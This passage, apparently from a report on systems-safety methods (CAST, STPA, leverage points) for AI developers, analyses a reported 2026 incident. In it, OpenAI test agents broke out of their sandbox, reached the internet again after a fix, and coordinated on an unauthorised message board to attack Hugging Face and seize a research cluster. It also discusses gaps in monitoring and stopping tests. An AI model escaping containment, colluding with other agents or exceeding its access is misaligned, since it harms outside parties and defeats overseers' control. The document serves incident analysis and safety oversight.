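2. **Model the control structure as it stood.** This includes controls that existed on paper but did not work.
3. **Examine each controller.** Investigators establish what it was responsible for, what it did, what it believed, and why its actions seemed sensible at the time.
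4. **Find flaws in the structure as a whole.** Poor communication, commercial pressure and gradual erosion affect many controllers at once, so investigators can miss them by studying one controller at a time.
5. **Write recommendations and follow them up.** Each one needs an owner and a later check on whether it worked.

Analysts can use CAST even when no machine has broken. In a master's thesis that MIT lists among its STAMP research, Braden Brower applied it to the overhaul of the aircraft carrier USS George Washington to study shipyard conditions that raise sailors' risk of suicide and substance abuse.

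### Why one root cause is not enough

Many investigations look for a single root cause. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, a set of lecture slides, warns that this gives an illusion of control. Investigators usually settle on an operator's error or a technical failure and ignore management. The organisation then fixes the symptom but not the process that caused it, so more symptoms follow, a pattern the slides compare to a game of "whack a mole".

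OpenAI had a similar experience before the attack. On 5 July its staff discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service. They took the service offline, closed the weakness they had found and rebuilt the service. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and by just after midnight on 8 July agents had reached the internet again through a different weakness. The repair dealt with the cause staff had identified, but agents still had a reason to look for another way out and nobody was monitoring their reasoning.

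Blaming a person would have been equally unhelpful. On 27 June, on-call staff had investigated an alert about the same kind of test and advised that it could continue. An investigator could call this advice the root cause and recommend better training. Kroll and colleagues describe how people in such positions become a "moral crumple zone", which absorbs the blame for a failure of the whole system. They cite the safety driver whom prosecutors charged after an Uber test car killed a cyclist in 2018, although the car's software had also failed to recognise the cyclist.

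The research organisation METR uses "root cause" in a different sense. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to find out whether particular training runs reinforced an agent's misbehaviour, and whether the developer's remedies would address this. CAST investigators would want the same information, but even if they traced the agents' behaviour to one training run, they would still have to explain why people who noticed it in May did not stop it.

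### What each party knew

The example below illustrates CAST by applying its questions to the public reports on the Hugging Face attack. It is not an official investigation, and someone who could read internal messages or interview staff might reach different conclusions.

Most of the evidence about people's decisions comes from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices on behalf of METR, with help from Redwood Research, another research organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

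The inquiry can't confirm who at OpenAI knew what. OpenAI set the inquiry's dates, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records the investigators read date from 7 July or later. The inquiry did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or its planned remedies. The investigators took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators state that the report notes any redaction important to their conclusions.

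The last column of the table is conjecture, because the public reports rarely explain why people acted as they did.

| Party and responsibility | What it knew | What it did | Why this may have seemed sensible |
|---|---|---|---|
| An internal OpenAI team, late May | An agent was using a message board, and there had been forbidden internet access | No public account of a warning to security leaders | It may have looked like a fault in one experiment |
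| On-call staff, who assess alerts, 27 June | A test of hacking ability had caused unusual network activity, and its agents were using a message board | Advised that the test need not stop | Agents in such a test are meant to attack things |
| Leaders of OpenAI's incident response, 5 to 7 July | Agents had taken over an internal service; the message board and its significance were not apparent to them | Had the service repaired; testing resumed | Staff had closed the weakness they knew about |
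| Hugging Face, which protects its own systems, 16 July | Someone had broken in | Announced the attack publicly | Users needed to know, even without a culprit |
| OpenAI's security staff, 17 to 20 July | Hugging Face's announcement, then their own alert on 19 July | Asked about OpenAI's data, then stopped the tests and told Hugging Face of the connection | Until 20 July they had no evidence linking the two events |

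The team that designed or chose the test also belongs in the control structure. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. Wijk and colleagues explain that some tasks were impossible by mistake, and that these are not always easy to identify. A CAST investigator would ask who was responsible for removing impossible tasks, and whether anyone had considered what a persistent agent might do when given one.

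### Flaws in the structure as a whole

The table shows a fault in feedback that is hard to see from any one row. People in OpenAI had noticed the message board in late May and again on 27 June, but the leaders of the July response were not aware of its existence or importance. They therefore had the wrong process model and treated the event as a break-in to one service, when agents from supposedly separate tests were sharing what they had learned.

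Monitoring had a related gap. Before the attack, OpenAI already used AI monitors to read its models' written reasoning, mostly for internal coding work and many of its main training runs, but none of these monitors ran on the tests involved. Its 99.9% coverage figure applied only to internal coding traffic, so it did not include those tests.

OpenAI was also slow to use its authority to stop the tests. On 19 July an alert reached OpenAI at 12:03, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. During that time, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. The public timeline doesn't show how much of the delay was spent on detection, decision and action, so outsiders can't tell which to shorten first.

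Disclosure between the companies depended partly on luck. OpenAI found a weakness in the internal service on 5 July and told the supplier the next day. It first contacted Hugging Face about the break-in on 17 July, as a customer worried about its own data. Three days later, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored, and asked the company to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack, and had found the address of an OpenAI system in its own evidence. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, this exchange was how OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible. OpenAI made its role public the next day.

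Each company held part of the explanation, so a CAST investigator would ask when Hugging Face first noticed the OpenAI address and whether it had anyone to call. Agents had also written to Hugging Face without permission in late May, though OpenAI has not linked this to the July attack. If OpenAI's staff noticed the May activity at the time, someone should have been responsible for deciding whether to tell Hugging Face.

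OpenAI's account of its initial response mentions contact with Hugging Face, suppliers, lawyers and outside experts. It doesn't mention a report to any government, though OpenAI may still have made one. An investigator would need to know the dates of any official notices and who decided whether incident-reporting law required one.

### Changes and how to check them

OpenAI announced many changes in August, several of them unfinished. The table pairs four flaws with the announced remedy and a possible follow-up check.

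| Flaw | OpenAI's remedy | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Early observations did not inform the July response | Rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, by severity | Have a research team file a practice report and see whether it reaches the response leaders |
| Monitors did not cover the tests | Monitoring of all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools | Compare the list of runs with the list of monitored runs |
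| Rules on stopping and restarting were not clear enough | Named teams and clearer decision rights | Review who approved each restart and what evidence they had |
| Stopping the tests took hours | A tool for halting tests across the company | Time a stop at night |

The most specific change concerns alerts. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, staff have 30 minutes from being paged to establish that the alert is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. If OpenAI meets both targets, the decision to pause should come within about an hour of detection. That is much faster than on 19 July, but agents can still do a great deal in that time.

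The rule also shifts the burden of proof. The alert on 27 June was genuine, so under the new rule staff would have had to pause the test if the system had classed the alert as severe. Kroll and colleagues argue that permission to raise a concern does little unless the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat the concern as decisive. OpenAI's rule comes close to such an agreement. Its weakness is that managers who find the pauses expensive could raise the threshold for classing an alert as severe.

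OpenAI's published plan assigns few of the remedies to a named role and gives few completion dates. The company may have both internally, but outsiders who can't see them cannot easily tell whether a remedy is late or has been dropped.

### Comparing the record with earlier disasters

Kroll and colleagues draw six lessons from earlier disasters and think AI developers have not learned them. The lessons on poor risk perception and harmful incentives are especially relevant here, as is their advice to keep traceable records of decisions.

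Risk perception has the strongest support in the 2026 record. Before the Challenger disaster, different teams at NASA and its contractors knew about the danger, but the organisation did not bring that knowledge together. Similarly, OpenAI's response leaders did not know what other staff had seen. The case also resembles that of the Therac-25, a radiation machine that killed and injured patients in the 1980s. Overconfidence in its design led operators and regulators to discount reports of incidents. But on 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff knew about the message board and judged that the test could continue, so better communication alone might not have changed their decision.

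The Challenger comparison has limits. A few engineers repeatedly warned against launching in the cold, and managers went ahead. Nothing in the public record of the OpenAI incident shows that anyone asked for the tests to stop and was overruled.

The evidence on incentives is much weaker. With the 737 MAX, business pressure led Boeing to suppress safety work on a new flight-control subsystem. Boeing told regulators that a similar subsystem had performed well on a military tanker, but did not tell pilots about important differences. Two fatal crashes followed. OpenAI resumed testing within two days of a serious compromise, which could suggest a similar hurry, but could equally mean that staff believed they had fixed the problem. An investigator would need to know who approved the restart, what deadlines they faced, and whether a longer pause would have had any downside for them.

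Wijk and colleagues write that METR depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. They say these concerns influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions in the independent inquiry, though they stand by their conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior, reasoning* objected to OpenAI's terms and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the US National Transportation Safety Board, by law if necessary. That would also let investigators examine the decisions that OpenAI placed out of scope.

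**Traceability** is the ability to connect a system's behaviour to the decisions behind it. Kroll and colleagues observe that software tools automatically keep a history of every version, while people record their reasons for changing goals or requirements haphazardly, if at all. OpenAI's public account likewise gives the agents' actions to the minute, but not the reasoning behind the advice of 27 June or the name or role of the person who approved the restart. OpenAI may have recorded this information internally, so the public evidence does not establish that traceability was lost.

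### The problem of hindsight

After an accident, investigators know which of many small oddities mattered. Almost any organisation has unanswered warnings and unclear responsibilities, so a determined investigator could find flaws in one that had simply been unlucky. Axios' headline *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is accurate, but the people who saw those signs did not know that a breach would follow.

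Investigators using CAST reconstruct the situation as each person saw it. They assume that people were trying to do their jobs well, and they choose their words carefully. *Causal Analysis based on System Theory*, joelparkerhenderson's summary of Leveson's handbook, treats "should have" as a sign of hindsight. OpenAI concluded in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but its blog post from the same day used "should" in place of "could". Instead of making either statement, a CAST investigator would ask what the staff believed the signals meant.

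*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an essay by one of the independent investigators, gives some reason to judge the on-call staff leniently. If a specialist in AI risk did not expect the attack, the staff could hardly have been certain of it in June. But they did not need to foresee an attack on another company to recognise that agents were communicating in a way nobody had authorised.

This approach protects individuals from unfair blame, but it does less to keep hindsight from biasing the findings about structure. An investigator who knows the outcome can still pick out whichever missing report or unclear role fits it. One safeguard is to check whether anyone had identified the flaw beforehand. In June 2026, before the attack, Carlucci and colleagues reported that public documents did not establish who at an AI developer could pause or restrict a model. In August, OpenAI promised to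 clarify who may pause or end dangerous activity. The match suggests that OpenAI had the same gap, but findings about a composite developer do not prove it.

Another safeguard is to compare the accident with similar events that ended harmlessly. If on-call staff had dealt with a hundred alerts like the one on 27 June and all had been harmless, their advice would look reasonable, and pausing every such test would be disruptive. If there had been only three such alerts, the case for an automatic pause would be much stronger. OpenAI has not published the number.

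The same caution applies to OpenAI's claim that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. During its investigation, OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to recognise the kinds of behaviour involved. If the current system includes those improvements, it has an advantage that no monitor could have had in July. A fairer test would use incidents its designers had not studied and would also count false alarms.

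## What trials of STPA have shown

A hazard analysis needs the same kind of test as a monitor. Analysts should look for flaws they do not already know about, and someone should count the false alarms as well as the hits. Few studies of STPA come close to this. Many are demonstrations, in which analysts apply the method to a system and list what they find. Rising and Leveson (2018), in *Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis of space launch vehicles*, used STPA to design a hypothetical small rocket, and showed that engineers can get requirements from it. Someone would have to apply fault trees or FMEA to the same rocket to find out whether they produce the same requirements.

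### Comparisons with older methods

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared STPA, FMEA and FTA with 21 students at the University of Stuttgart. They divided them at random into three groups of seven. Each group analysed the software of a train door controller, an anti-lock braking system and an aircraft collision-warning system, using a different method for each. The groups rotated, so each method was used once on each system. Students had two hours of training in each method and two hours for each analysis, and they did not know the hypotheses. At the end of each session, the group agreed on a list of safety requirements for the software.

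| Method | Average share of all requirements listed | Average share of requirement types covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| FTA | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |

STPA was more effective than both FMEA (p = 0.021) and FTA (p = 0.001), but it also took longer, and these differences were statistically significant. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner measured efficiency by time alone and conclude that FMEA and FTA seem more efficient. However, the STPA groups took about 23% longer than the FMEA groups and their average share of the requirements was about 36% larger, so they produced slightly more per minute. The students found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use, although they were less positive about drawing STPA's diagrams.

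The first column of results shows how many requirements each group wrote down, as a share of the total from all three methods. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call this recall, which usually means the share of all real hazards that a method finds, but nobody had a complete list of those. The averages add up to 100%, which suggests that a requirement found with two methods counted twice. The researchers describe counting and classifying the requirements, but not checking whether each was correct.

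The classification may also have favoured STPA, because it drew partly on Leveson's own scheme of control flaws. The 21 students worked in groups, so each method's averages rest on only three lists. The systems were small pieces of control software that a group could analyse in an afternoon. The experiment did not test whether STPA's advantage extends to systems made up mostly of people and organisations, such as an AI developer.

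In a later comparison by Faisal Jamal, John Thomas and colleagues (2022), experts analysed a real system. One team used STPA and another used a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), the standard method in the process industry, in which a team asks what would happen if a flow, pressure or other quantity departed from its intended value. Neither team knew that flaws in the system had already caused a costly incident. The STPA team identified dangerous behaviour by people and automation that the HAZOP team missed, and made recommendations that would have prevented the incident.

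This is stronger evidence than a demonstration, because the researchers could check the teams' work against an answer the teams did not have. But only one team used each method, so the result may reflect the teams' skill as much as the methods. The result would also be weaker evidence if the STPA team made many other recommendations, since a long enough list is likely to include the right one.

Regulators have tried STPA too. In 2021 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reported on six seminars, four workshops and a discussion forum for its staff. Participants learned the method, and their experience with other methods did not hinder them. They used it to find real flaws in control designs that teams using traditional methods had overlooked, and they judged it a suitable complement to existing reviews. In 2024 the US Federal Aviation Administration reported on a similar exercise with its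 European counterpart, NASA and others, in which experts identified both benefits and limitations. These trials do not show how often STPA would outperform another method given the same time.

Some STPA studies deal with organisations, which makes them more relevant to AI companies. For a 2023 report to the US Food and Drug Administration, Leveson, Thomas and colleagues interviewed fifty people about how American laboratories, hospitals and agencies exchange diagnostic data. They identified hundreds of unsafe actions and causal scenarios, along with gaps in oversight between agencies, and made twelve recommendations. STPA can evidently handle a system made up largely of institutions. An analysis of this kind cannot show whether the recommendations reduced medical errors.

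Thomas, who wrote the STPA handbook with Leveson, was also an author of the HAZOP comparison and both regulators' reports. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also had a stake in the method, and later worked with Thomas on an STPA-based approach that they tried at BMW. These researchers' findings may be right, but a replication by researchers with no stake in STPA would be stronger evidence.

### Google's experience

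Among software companies, Google has the most experience with STPA. Its site reliability engineers, who keep its services running, first used the method in 2020, according to *STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025). By March 2026, one of the presenters of *STPA for Software Workshop* (Klein, Barroso and Holthaus, 2026) had spent five years applying STPA and CAST to dozens of the company's critical internal systems. In an article published by USENIX, a computing association, Google says each analysis takes weeks of engineer time and reports finding hundreds of scenarios with a wide range of impacts.

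Google engineers tried STPA on a program they had designed but not yet built, which would keep road closures on Google Maps up to date. It would compare each file of current closures with the previous one and add whatever was new. In Google's podcast *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, the engineer Theo Klein recalls that everyone who looked at the design approved it. He then asked the developers for an hour and a half to try STPA, and they found about three gaps.

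One gap was in the program's process model, which assumed that the map matched the previous file. Suppose a parade closes a street and the attempt to add the closure to the map fails. When the next file arrives, the closure is in both the old file and the new one, so the program detects no change and never tries again. Drivers are then sent into the parade, although every component has done what its designers intended.

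This is good evidence that STPA can find a real flaw after an ordinary design review has missed it. It is weaker evidence for STPA in particular, because the developers might have found the same flaw in any structured ninety-minute session. Klein and his colleagues go further in their slides, saying "This incident never happened" and crediting STPA. They put the effort at 26 engineer-hours, compared with months to fix such a flaw in production. But nobody can confirm that the incident would have happened without STPA. A tester might have caught the flaw before launch, or the first failed closure might have been on a quiet street. *Mapping a Better Future with STPA* (Klein, 2025) claims more broadly that the method has "prevented major incidents", which is hard to confirm for the same reason.

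The USENIX article also describes an outage in 2021. Google gives each internal service a quota of computing resources, and an automatic program reduces the quota of any service that consistently uses less. The program received far too low a figure for one critical service, so it calculated a quota well below what the service needed. Google held the change for several weeks so that someone could object. But the system never notified anyone of the pending change, and the change caused a significant outage when it took effect.

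Google's engineers write that a scenario of this kind "quickly jumped out" when they analysed the program with STPA. If they did the analysis after the outage, hindsight may have led them to the usage figure. A judgement that STPA would have prevented a past incident is therefore weak evidence, even from careful and honest people.

The length of the list causes another problem. Suppose an analysis produces 300 scenarios and the company has time to deal with 30 before the next incident. If the engineers ranked the scenarios no better than chance, the one matching the incident would have a 10% chance of being among the 30. A reviewer who later finds it on the list may conclude that STPA would have prevented the incident, even though the company probably wouldn't have reached it in time. The reviewer would also be ignoring the effort needed to deal with the other 29.

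Google's ranking of scenarios is probably better than chance. According to the podcast, engineers on Google Maps consider how many ways a scenario could come about and, above all, the cost of preventing it. Snover, another Google engineer, contrasts this with MIT's approach, which he thinks suits nuclear plants because their designers have to solve every problem. Google's results therefore come from an adapted version of STPA, and an AI company with hundreds of scenarios and a release date would probably adapt it similarly.

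Google's engineers have also noticed that they often understand the feedback in their systems less well than the controls. They had paid close attention to how the quota program changed quotas, but much less to where its usage figures came from. An AI developer could check for the same imbalance with little effort.

### Applications to AI

Rismani and colleagues wanted to learn what analysts would have to change in STPA to use it on AI. They chose three systems that differ in model type and in how people use them.

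| System | Type of model | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis warnings for premature babies | Linear regression, a simple statistical model | A meeting with a developer and a data scientist, and a published paper |
| Automatic insulin doses for people with diabetes | Reinforcement learning | Monthly meetings with two researchers over eight months |
| Image generators used to plan videos | Generative models that turn text into images | Eight interviews and a workshop with fifteen people |

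The four steps of STPA worked for all three, but Rismani and colleagues adapted them and published the result as guidelines called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). PHASE expands the list of losses to cover social harms and poor performance as well as death and injury. For the insulin system, the losses include comfort and autonomy. PHASE also draws the boundaries of the analysis around the work of developing and using a model, because developers control the data and the design but have much less control over what the model learns.

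The same component can have different roles in the control structure. A sepsis warning is feedback if the doctor may ignore it, but if the hospital requires the doctor to act on it, the warning system is in effect a controller. An analyst therefore has to find out how people use the system, and may need to draw more than one version of the control structure.

The search for unsafe control actions is the step of STPA that Rismani and colleagues changed least. Some of the actions they found were malfunctions, such as an insulin pump failing to release a dose. Others came from poor design choices, such as a badly set filter on an image generator, or from poor coordination, such as safety requirements reaching developers too late. Their main addition to the loss scenarios is the case where a system's abilities change after retraining, an update or wider use, so that the existing safeguards no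 longer fit. The internal coding agent in the worked example has the same problem.

They claim that PHASE helps analysts find system-wide hazards, consider social causes, trace a harm to someone who can prevent it, and keep up with new hazards as a system changes. The sepsis case supports the first claim fairly well. An audit might find that the model performs acceptably, yet a doctor who trusts it too much could still misdiagnose a baby. The case also shows how tracing would work. The cause might lie in the training data, the model or the doctor's understanding of the warning, and different people can correct each of these.

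Support for the last claim, that PHASE helps people keep up with change, is weaker because the study describes only one round of analysis for each system. Testing the claim would require researchers to analyse a system, wait for it to change and analyse it again. One researcher did all three analyses and led the work of identifying their benefits. She checked the hazards against published research and with experts, and her co-authors reviewed the analyses, but nobody applied another method to the same systems. None of the three systems was an AI agent of the kind developers now use internally.

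Barrett and colleagues instead provide prompts for analysts, each linking a part of the control loop to properties of AI that could make it fail. An analyst goes through the controller's decision rules, its process model, the controlled process, the channels for commands and feedback, and the delays between them. The AI may be the controller or the controlled process. As an example, they apply the prompts to a national intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chat messages.

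The prompts cover only simple control loops already in operation. Barrett and colleagues do not try to address alignment, or whether anyone should train or deploy a more capable system. They also have not yet fully dealt with systems of several AI agents, AI that improves itself, or arrangements with no single controller. These exclusions are reasonable for a first version, but they matter a lot for AI developers. In the attack on Hugging Face, hundreds of agents cooperated, and an analyst who treated each agent as a separate loop could easily have missed the message board that connected them.

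Supporters of STPA for the most capable AI models argue that a structured analysis finds causes that an unstructured one could miss. This is plausible, and Google's road closures are an example from ordinary software. To test it for AI, researchers could secretly plant flaws in a system and give two teams the same amount of time to analyse it, with only one team using STPA. They could test Barrett and colleagues' prompts in the same way, by giving them to half of the analysts.

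### Whether different analysts find the same hazards

If two teams can use STPA on the same system and produce very different lists, comparing one STPA team with one HAZOP team reveals little about the methods. Agreement between analysts is therefore useful in itself and necessary for interpreting the other trials.

The Stuttgart experiment cannot show how much the analyst affects the results, because only one group used each method on each system. The students compared their individual lists before agreeing on a common one, and the differences would have been informative, but the researchers analysed only the common lists. Other evidence suggests that the analyst makes a considerable difference. When De Troya and colleagues asked city staff and outsiders to annotate the same map of a Dutch welfare system, the groups added different things. Rismani and colleagues accept that analysts' values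 and assumptions affect the result. They suggest having several analysts, preferably with different backgrounds, analyse the same system and compare their lists.

Comparing lists in this way can also give a rough idea of how much everyone has missed. Suppose one team finds 40 hazards, another finds 50, and 30 appear on both lists. Together they have found 60. The second team found 30 of the first team's 40, or 75%. If it found the same proportion of all the hazards there are, its 50 are 75% of the total, which gives:

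estimated total = 40 × 50 ÷ 30 ≈ 67

About 7 hazards would then remain undiscovered. If only 10 hazards appeared on both lists, the teams would have found 80 between them, but the estimated total would be 200, leaving 120 undiscovered. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations. It assumes that the teams work independently and that all hazards are equally easy to find. Both teams may overlook the more obscure hazards, so the true total is probably higher. The teams also have to agree on when two differently worded entries describe the same hazard.

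STPA divides the work into many small, standard questions, so a language model can plausibly do more of it than it could in an unstructured discussion. But someone still has to check the output. At two minutes each, a person would need more than eight hours to read and check the 250 or so loss scenarios that a model helped Carlucci and colleagues generate.

The study was not designed to show whether the model's help made the list more complete than one people would have written alone. A proper test would use systems with known flaws to compare people working alone, a model working alone, and people working with a model. It would count wrong suggestions as well as right ones.

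If two teams use the same model, they are also likely to miss the same things. Their lists would then agree more closely, which would lower the estimate of undiscovered hazards even though neither team had become better at finding them. If a company analyses its own AI agent with the help of the agent's underlying model, a weakness in that model could affect both the agent and the analysis. Until someone has measured these effects, it is safer for at least one team to make its list without a model before seeing any suggestions.

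### Whether STPA reduces harm at an AI developer

No published trial appears to have measured this. The studies of AI count or describe hazards, and Google's reports concern the reliability of its services. Outside researchers rarely have enough access to an AI company to run such a trial, and even a company testing the method on itself would have too few serious incidents to learn much from them.

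Suppose a company averages four serious incidents a year, adopts STPA, and has two the next year. This wouldn't show that STPA halved its incidents. If incidents occur independently at an average of four a year, about 24% of years would have two or fewer by chance. The company may also have changed its models, staff and monitoring in the meantime.

A company could learn more from events it can produce on purpose. If it had twelve internal projects that use AI agents, it could draw lots to decide which six to analyse first. After making the recommended changes, it could send practice alerts through all twelve and compare how long each project took to stop its agents and how many planted flaws its staff noticed. It would also need to record the hours spent and the harmless work interrupted. The other six projects could be analysed afterwards.

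To test STPA's predictions, analysts could give an outsider their list of scenarios at the start of a year, along with a list another team had made using a different method. When incidents occurred, reviewers who did not know which method had produced which list could check whether either list had included them, how highly it had ranked them, and whether anyone had acted.

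## Choosing where to intervene: leverage points

A company that has finished a hazard analysis may have hundreds of loss scenarios and dozens of proposed remedies, but time to implement only a few. Ranking the remedies by the losses they would prevent does not show which ones will last. Some change how the whole organisation behaves, while others fade within a year because the pressures that caused the problem are still there. Leverage-point analysis helps to distinguish the two. It comes from system dynamics, Forrester's field, which studies how companies, cities and economies change over time.

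### Stocks, flows and loops

A stock is an amount that has built up by a given moment, such as the water in a bath or the number of unresolved safety findings. Flows are the rates at which a stock fills and drains. A team can resolve more findings every month and still fall further behind if new ones arrive faster, and it may not notice if it tracks only its own output.

A delay is the time between a change and its effect. Suppose a backlog grows by 10 findings a quarter, and hiring and training a reviewer takes three quarters. By the time the new reviewer starts, the backlog is 30 findings larger than when the manager decided to hire. Delays also lead people to overcorrect. A manager who sees no improvement after two quarters may hire more reviewers, and then have too many once they are all at work.

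A feedback loop exists when a change in a stock affects the flows that fill or drain it. A balancing loop counteracts the change, as when a safety team cuts an agent's permissions because alerts are piling up. A reinforcing loop amplifies the change. For example, a company with a better model attracts more customers and spends the revenue on computing to train an even better model. Reinforcing loops can also make a problem worse, as when overworked reviewers resign, their colleagues inherit the work, and more of them resign.

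To classify a loop, the analyst marks each link with a plus if the two variables it connects change in the same direction and a minus if they change in opposite directions. An odd number of minus signs makes the loop balancing, and an even number (including zero) makes it reinforcing. In the safety team example, more alerts lead to fewer permissions (minus), and fewer permissions lead to fewer alerts (plus), so the loop is balancing.

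The control loops in an STPA diagram are balancing loops. Rules that legislators revise as evidence comes in work the same way. Leverage-point analysis also covers reinforcing loops, which often have no controller and so may not appear in a control structure.

### Meadows's twelve places

The table gives Meadows's full list in her order, from 12, the weakest, to 1, the strongest. The examples are illustrative.

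| No. | Place to intervene | Example for AI |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Numbers | Lower the amount of training compute above which a model needs extra tests |
| 11 | Buffers, meaning stocks large enough to absorb shocks | Keep spare reviewers for busy release weeks |
| 10 | The physical layout of stocks and flows | Run dangerous tests on computers with no route to the internet |
| 9 | Delays | Shorten the time between an agent's action and the alert |
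| 8 | The strength of balancing loops | Let the staff who monitor an agent stop it |
| 7 | The strength of reinforcing loops | Reduce the reward for releasing first |
| 6 | Information flows | Publish the number of open safety findings, or who profits from a release |
| 5 | Rules | Forbid a release while too many findings are open |
| 4 | The power to change the system's structure | Let an outside body add new tests as new dangers appear |
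| 3 | Goals | Judge executives on harm avoided as well as on market share |
| 2 | The outlook from which the goals arise | Question the belief that someone else will build it anyway |
| 1 | The ability to step outside any outlook | Treat every theory of AI risk, including one's own, as provisional |

Meadows thought people spend almost all their effort changing numbers, although this usually leaves the system's feedback loops as they were. She made an exception for changes that push the system past a point where a different loop becomes dominant.

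Changing an information flow can be cheap. Meadows gives the example of a 1986 US law that required factories to report the toxic chemicals they released. She writes that emissions had fallen by 40% by 1990, although the law set no limit on them. The drop is some evidence that disclosure worked, but the factories reported their own emissions, and other pressures were also at work.

Meadows uses "goal" to mean what a system pursues in practice, which an observer infers from its behaviour. Executives can rewrite a mission statement without changing the system's goal.

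A measure's place on the list depends on what it changes. Raising or lowering a compute threshold changes a number. Requiring extra tests above the threshold adds a rule, and deciding who may move the threshold concerns the power to change the structure. An entry such as "compute thresholds" is therefore too vague to place.

The analysis has four steps:

1. Draw the stocks, flows and loops behind the behaviour that needs to change.
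2. Find which loop dominates at present. One way is to cut a link, on paper or in a simulation, and see whether the behaviour changes.
3. Place each proposed measure on the list.
4. Ask what will resist it, including who would lose by it and which loops would push the other way.

### A backlog of safety findings

Suppose a company releases a model every quarter. Each release brings 40 safety findings, such as new ways round its filters, and staff resolve 30 a quarter. The backlog follows a simple rule:

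new backlog = old backlog + new findings − findings resolved

A backlog that starts at 20 findings and grows by 10 a quarter reaches 100 after two years. Staff would then need ten months to clear it, even if no more findings arrived.

The diagram for this example has one stock and two flows but no loop. The backlog affects neither the number of releases nor the rate at which staff resolve findings, so nothing stops it from growing. Raising the team's capacity by a fifth, to 36 findings a quarter, would slow the growth to 4 a quarter but would not change the diagram's structure.

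The company could instead hold the next release until the backlog falls below 50. This rule creates a balancing loop, in which a larger backlog leads to fewer releases, which bring fewer findings, so the backlog shrinks. With the original staff, the backlog rises from 20 to 30, 40 and 50. The company then holds a release for one quarter, the backlog drops back to 20, and the cycle repeats.

The table compares several measures, assuming that a quarter without a release brings no new findings.

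| Measure | Releases in two years | Highest backlog at a quarter's end | What happens in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 100 | The backlog grows by 10 a quarter |
| Capacity up by a fifth | 8 | 52 | The backlog grows by 4 a quarter |
| Hold releases until the backlog is below 50 | 6 | 50 | Three releases every four quarters; backlog between 20 and 50 |
| Both | 8 | 52 | Nine releases every ten quarters; backlog between 16 and 52 |

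Under the rule, the company releases only as often as its staff can keep up, since three releases bring 120 findings and staff resolve 120 in four quarters. The rule also means that hiring more reviewers allows more releases, rather than only slowing the growth of the backlog. The managers who most want to release therefore have a reason to pay for reviewers.

Raising capacity by a third, to 40 findings a quarter, would also stop the backlog from growing, without any rule, so the example does not prove that changing a rule works better than changing a number. But the backlog would start growing again as soon as a new model brought 50 findings, whereas the rule would allow fewer releases in that case.

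The rule also has weaknesses. It counts all findings equally, however serious they are, and staff can keep the count low by testing less, merging several findings into one, or closing findings without fixing them. The loop would then keep the count under control even as the danger grew. A second team could guard against this by sampling closed findings and repeating some of the tests. Engineers may also add features during a hold, so the delayed release brings more than 40 findings.

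### When a rival releases

Suppose a rival releases a model while the company is holding one back, and customers begin to leave. An early release by either company raises the other's expected losses, which encourages the other to release earlier next time. Both links are positive, so the loop is reinforcing.

This loop also works faster than the rule's. Sales staff can count lost customers within days, while an unresolved finding may cause no harm for a year, and nobody can count the accidents that a hold prevented.

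Managers under this pressure would probably keep the rule but might raise the level once, from 50 to 80, for what seem good reasons. The company could then make three more releases before the backlog reached 80. After that it would have to hold one release every four quarters, as before, but with 30 more unresolved findings at every point in the cycle. If managers raised the level every time it was about to delay a release, the backlog would grow by 10 a quarter, as if there were no rule. FRAM analysts look for this kind of drift, and the model makes its cause visible.

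The analyst can now look for measures that would withstand the competitive pressure. The company could give someone whose pay does not depend on the release the power to raise the level. It could publish its backlog so that customers can take it into account. Regulators could apply the same rule to both companies, so that neither loses customers by holding back. The case for all three measures depends on the assumption that competition is strong enough to gradually weaken the rule.

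### Evidence on racing

Developers of the leading AI systems have said that no company could slow down by itself, but they have an interest in that being true. Researchers have recently examined the claim in other ways.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) studied how people respond to a rival's risk-taking. It analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online, each of whom played a company racing against one other company. In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. After five rounds, the race had a 20% chance of ending at the close of each round. When it ended, the player in front won 100 units of experimental currency.

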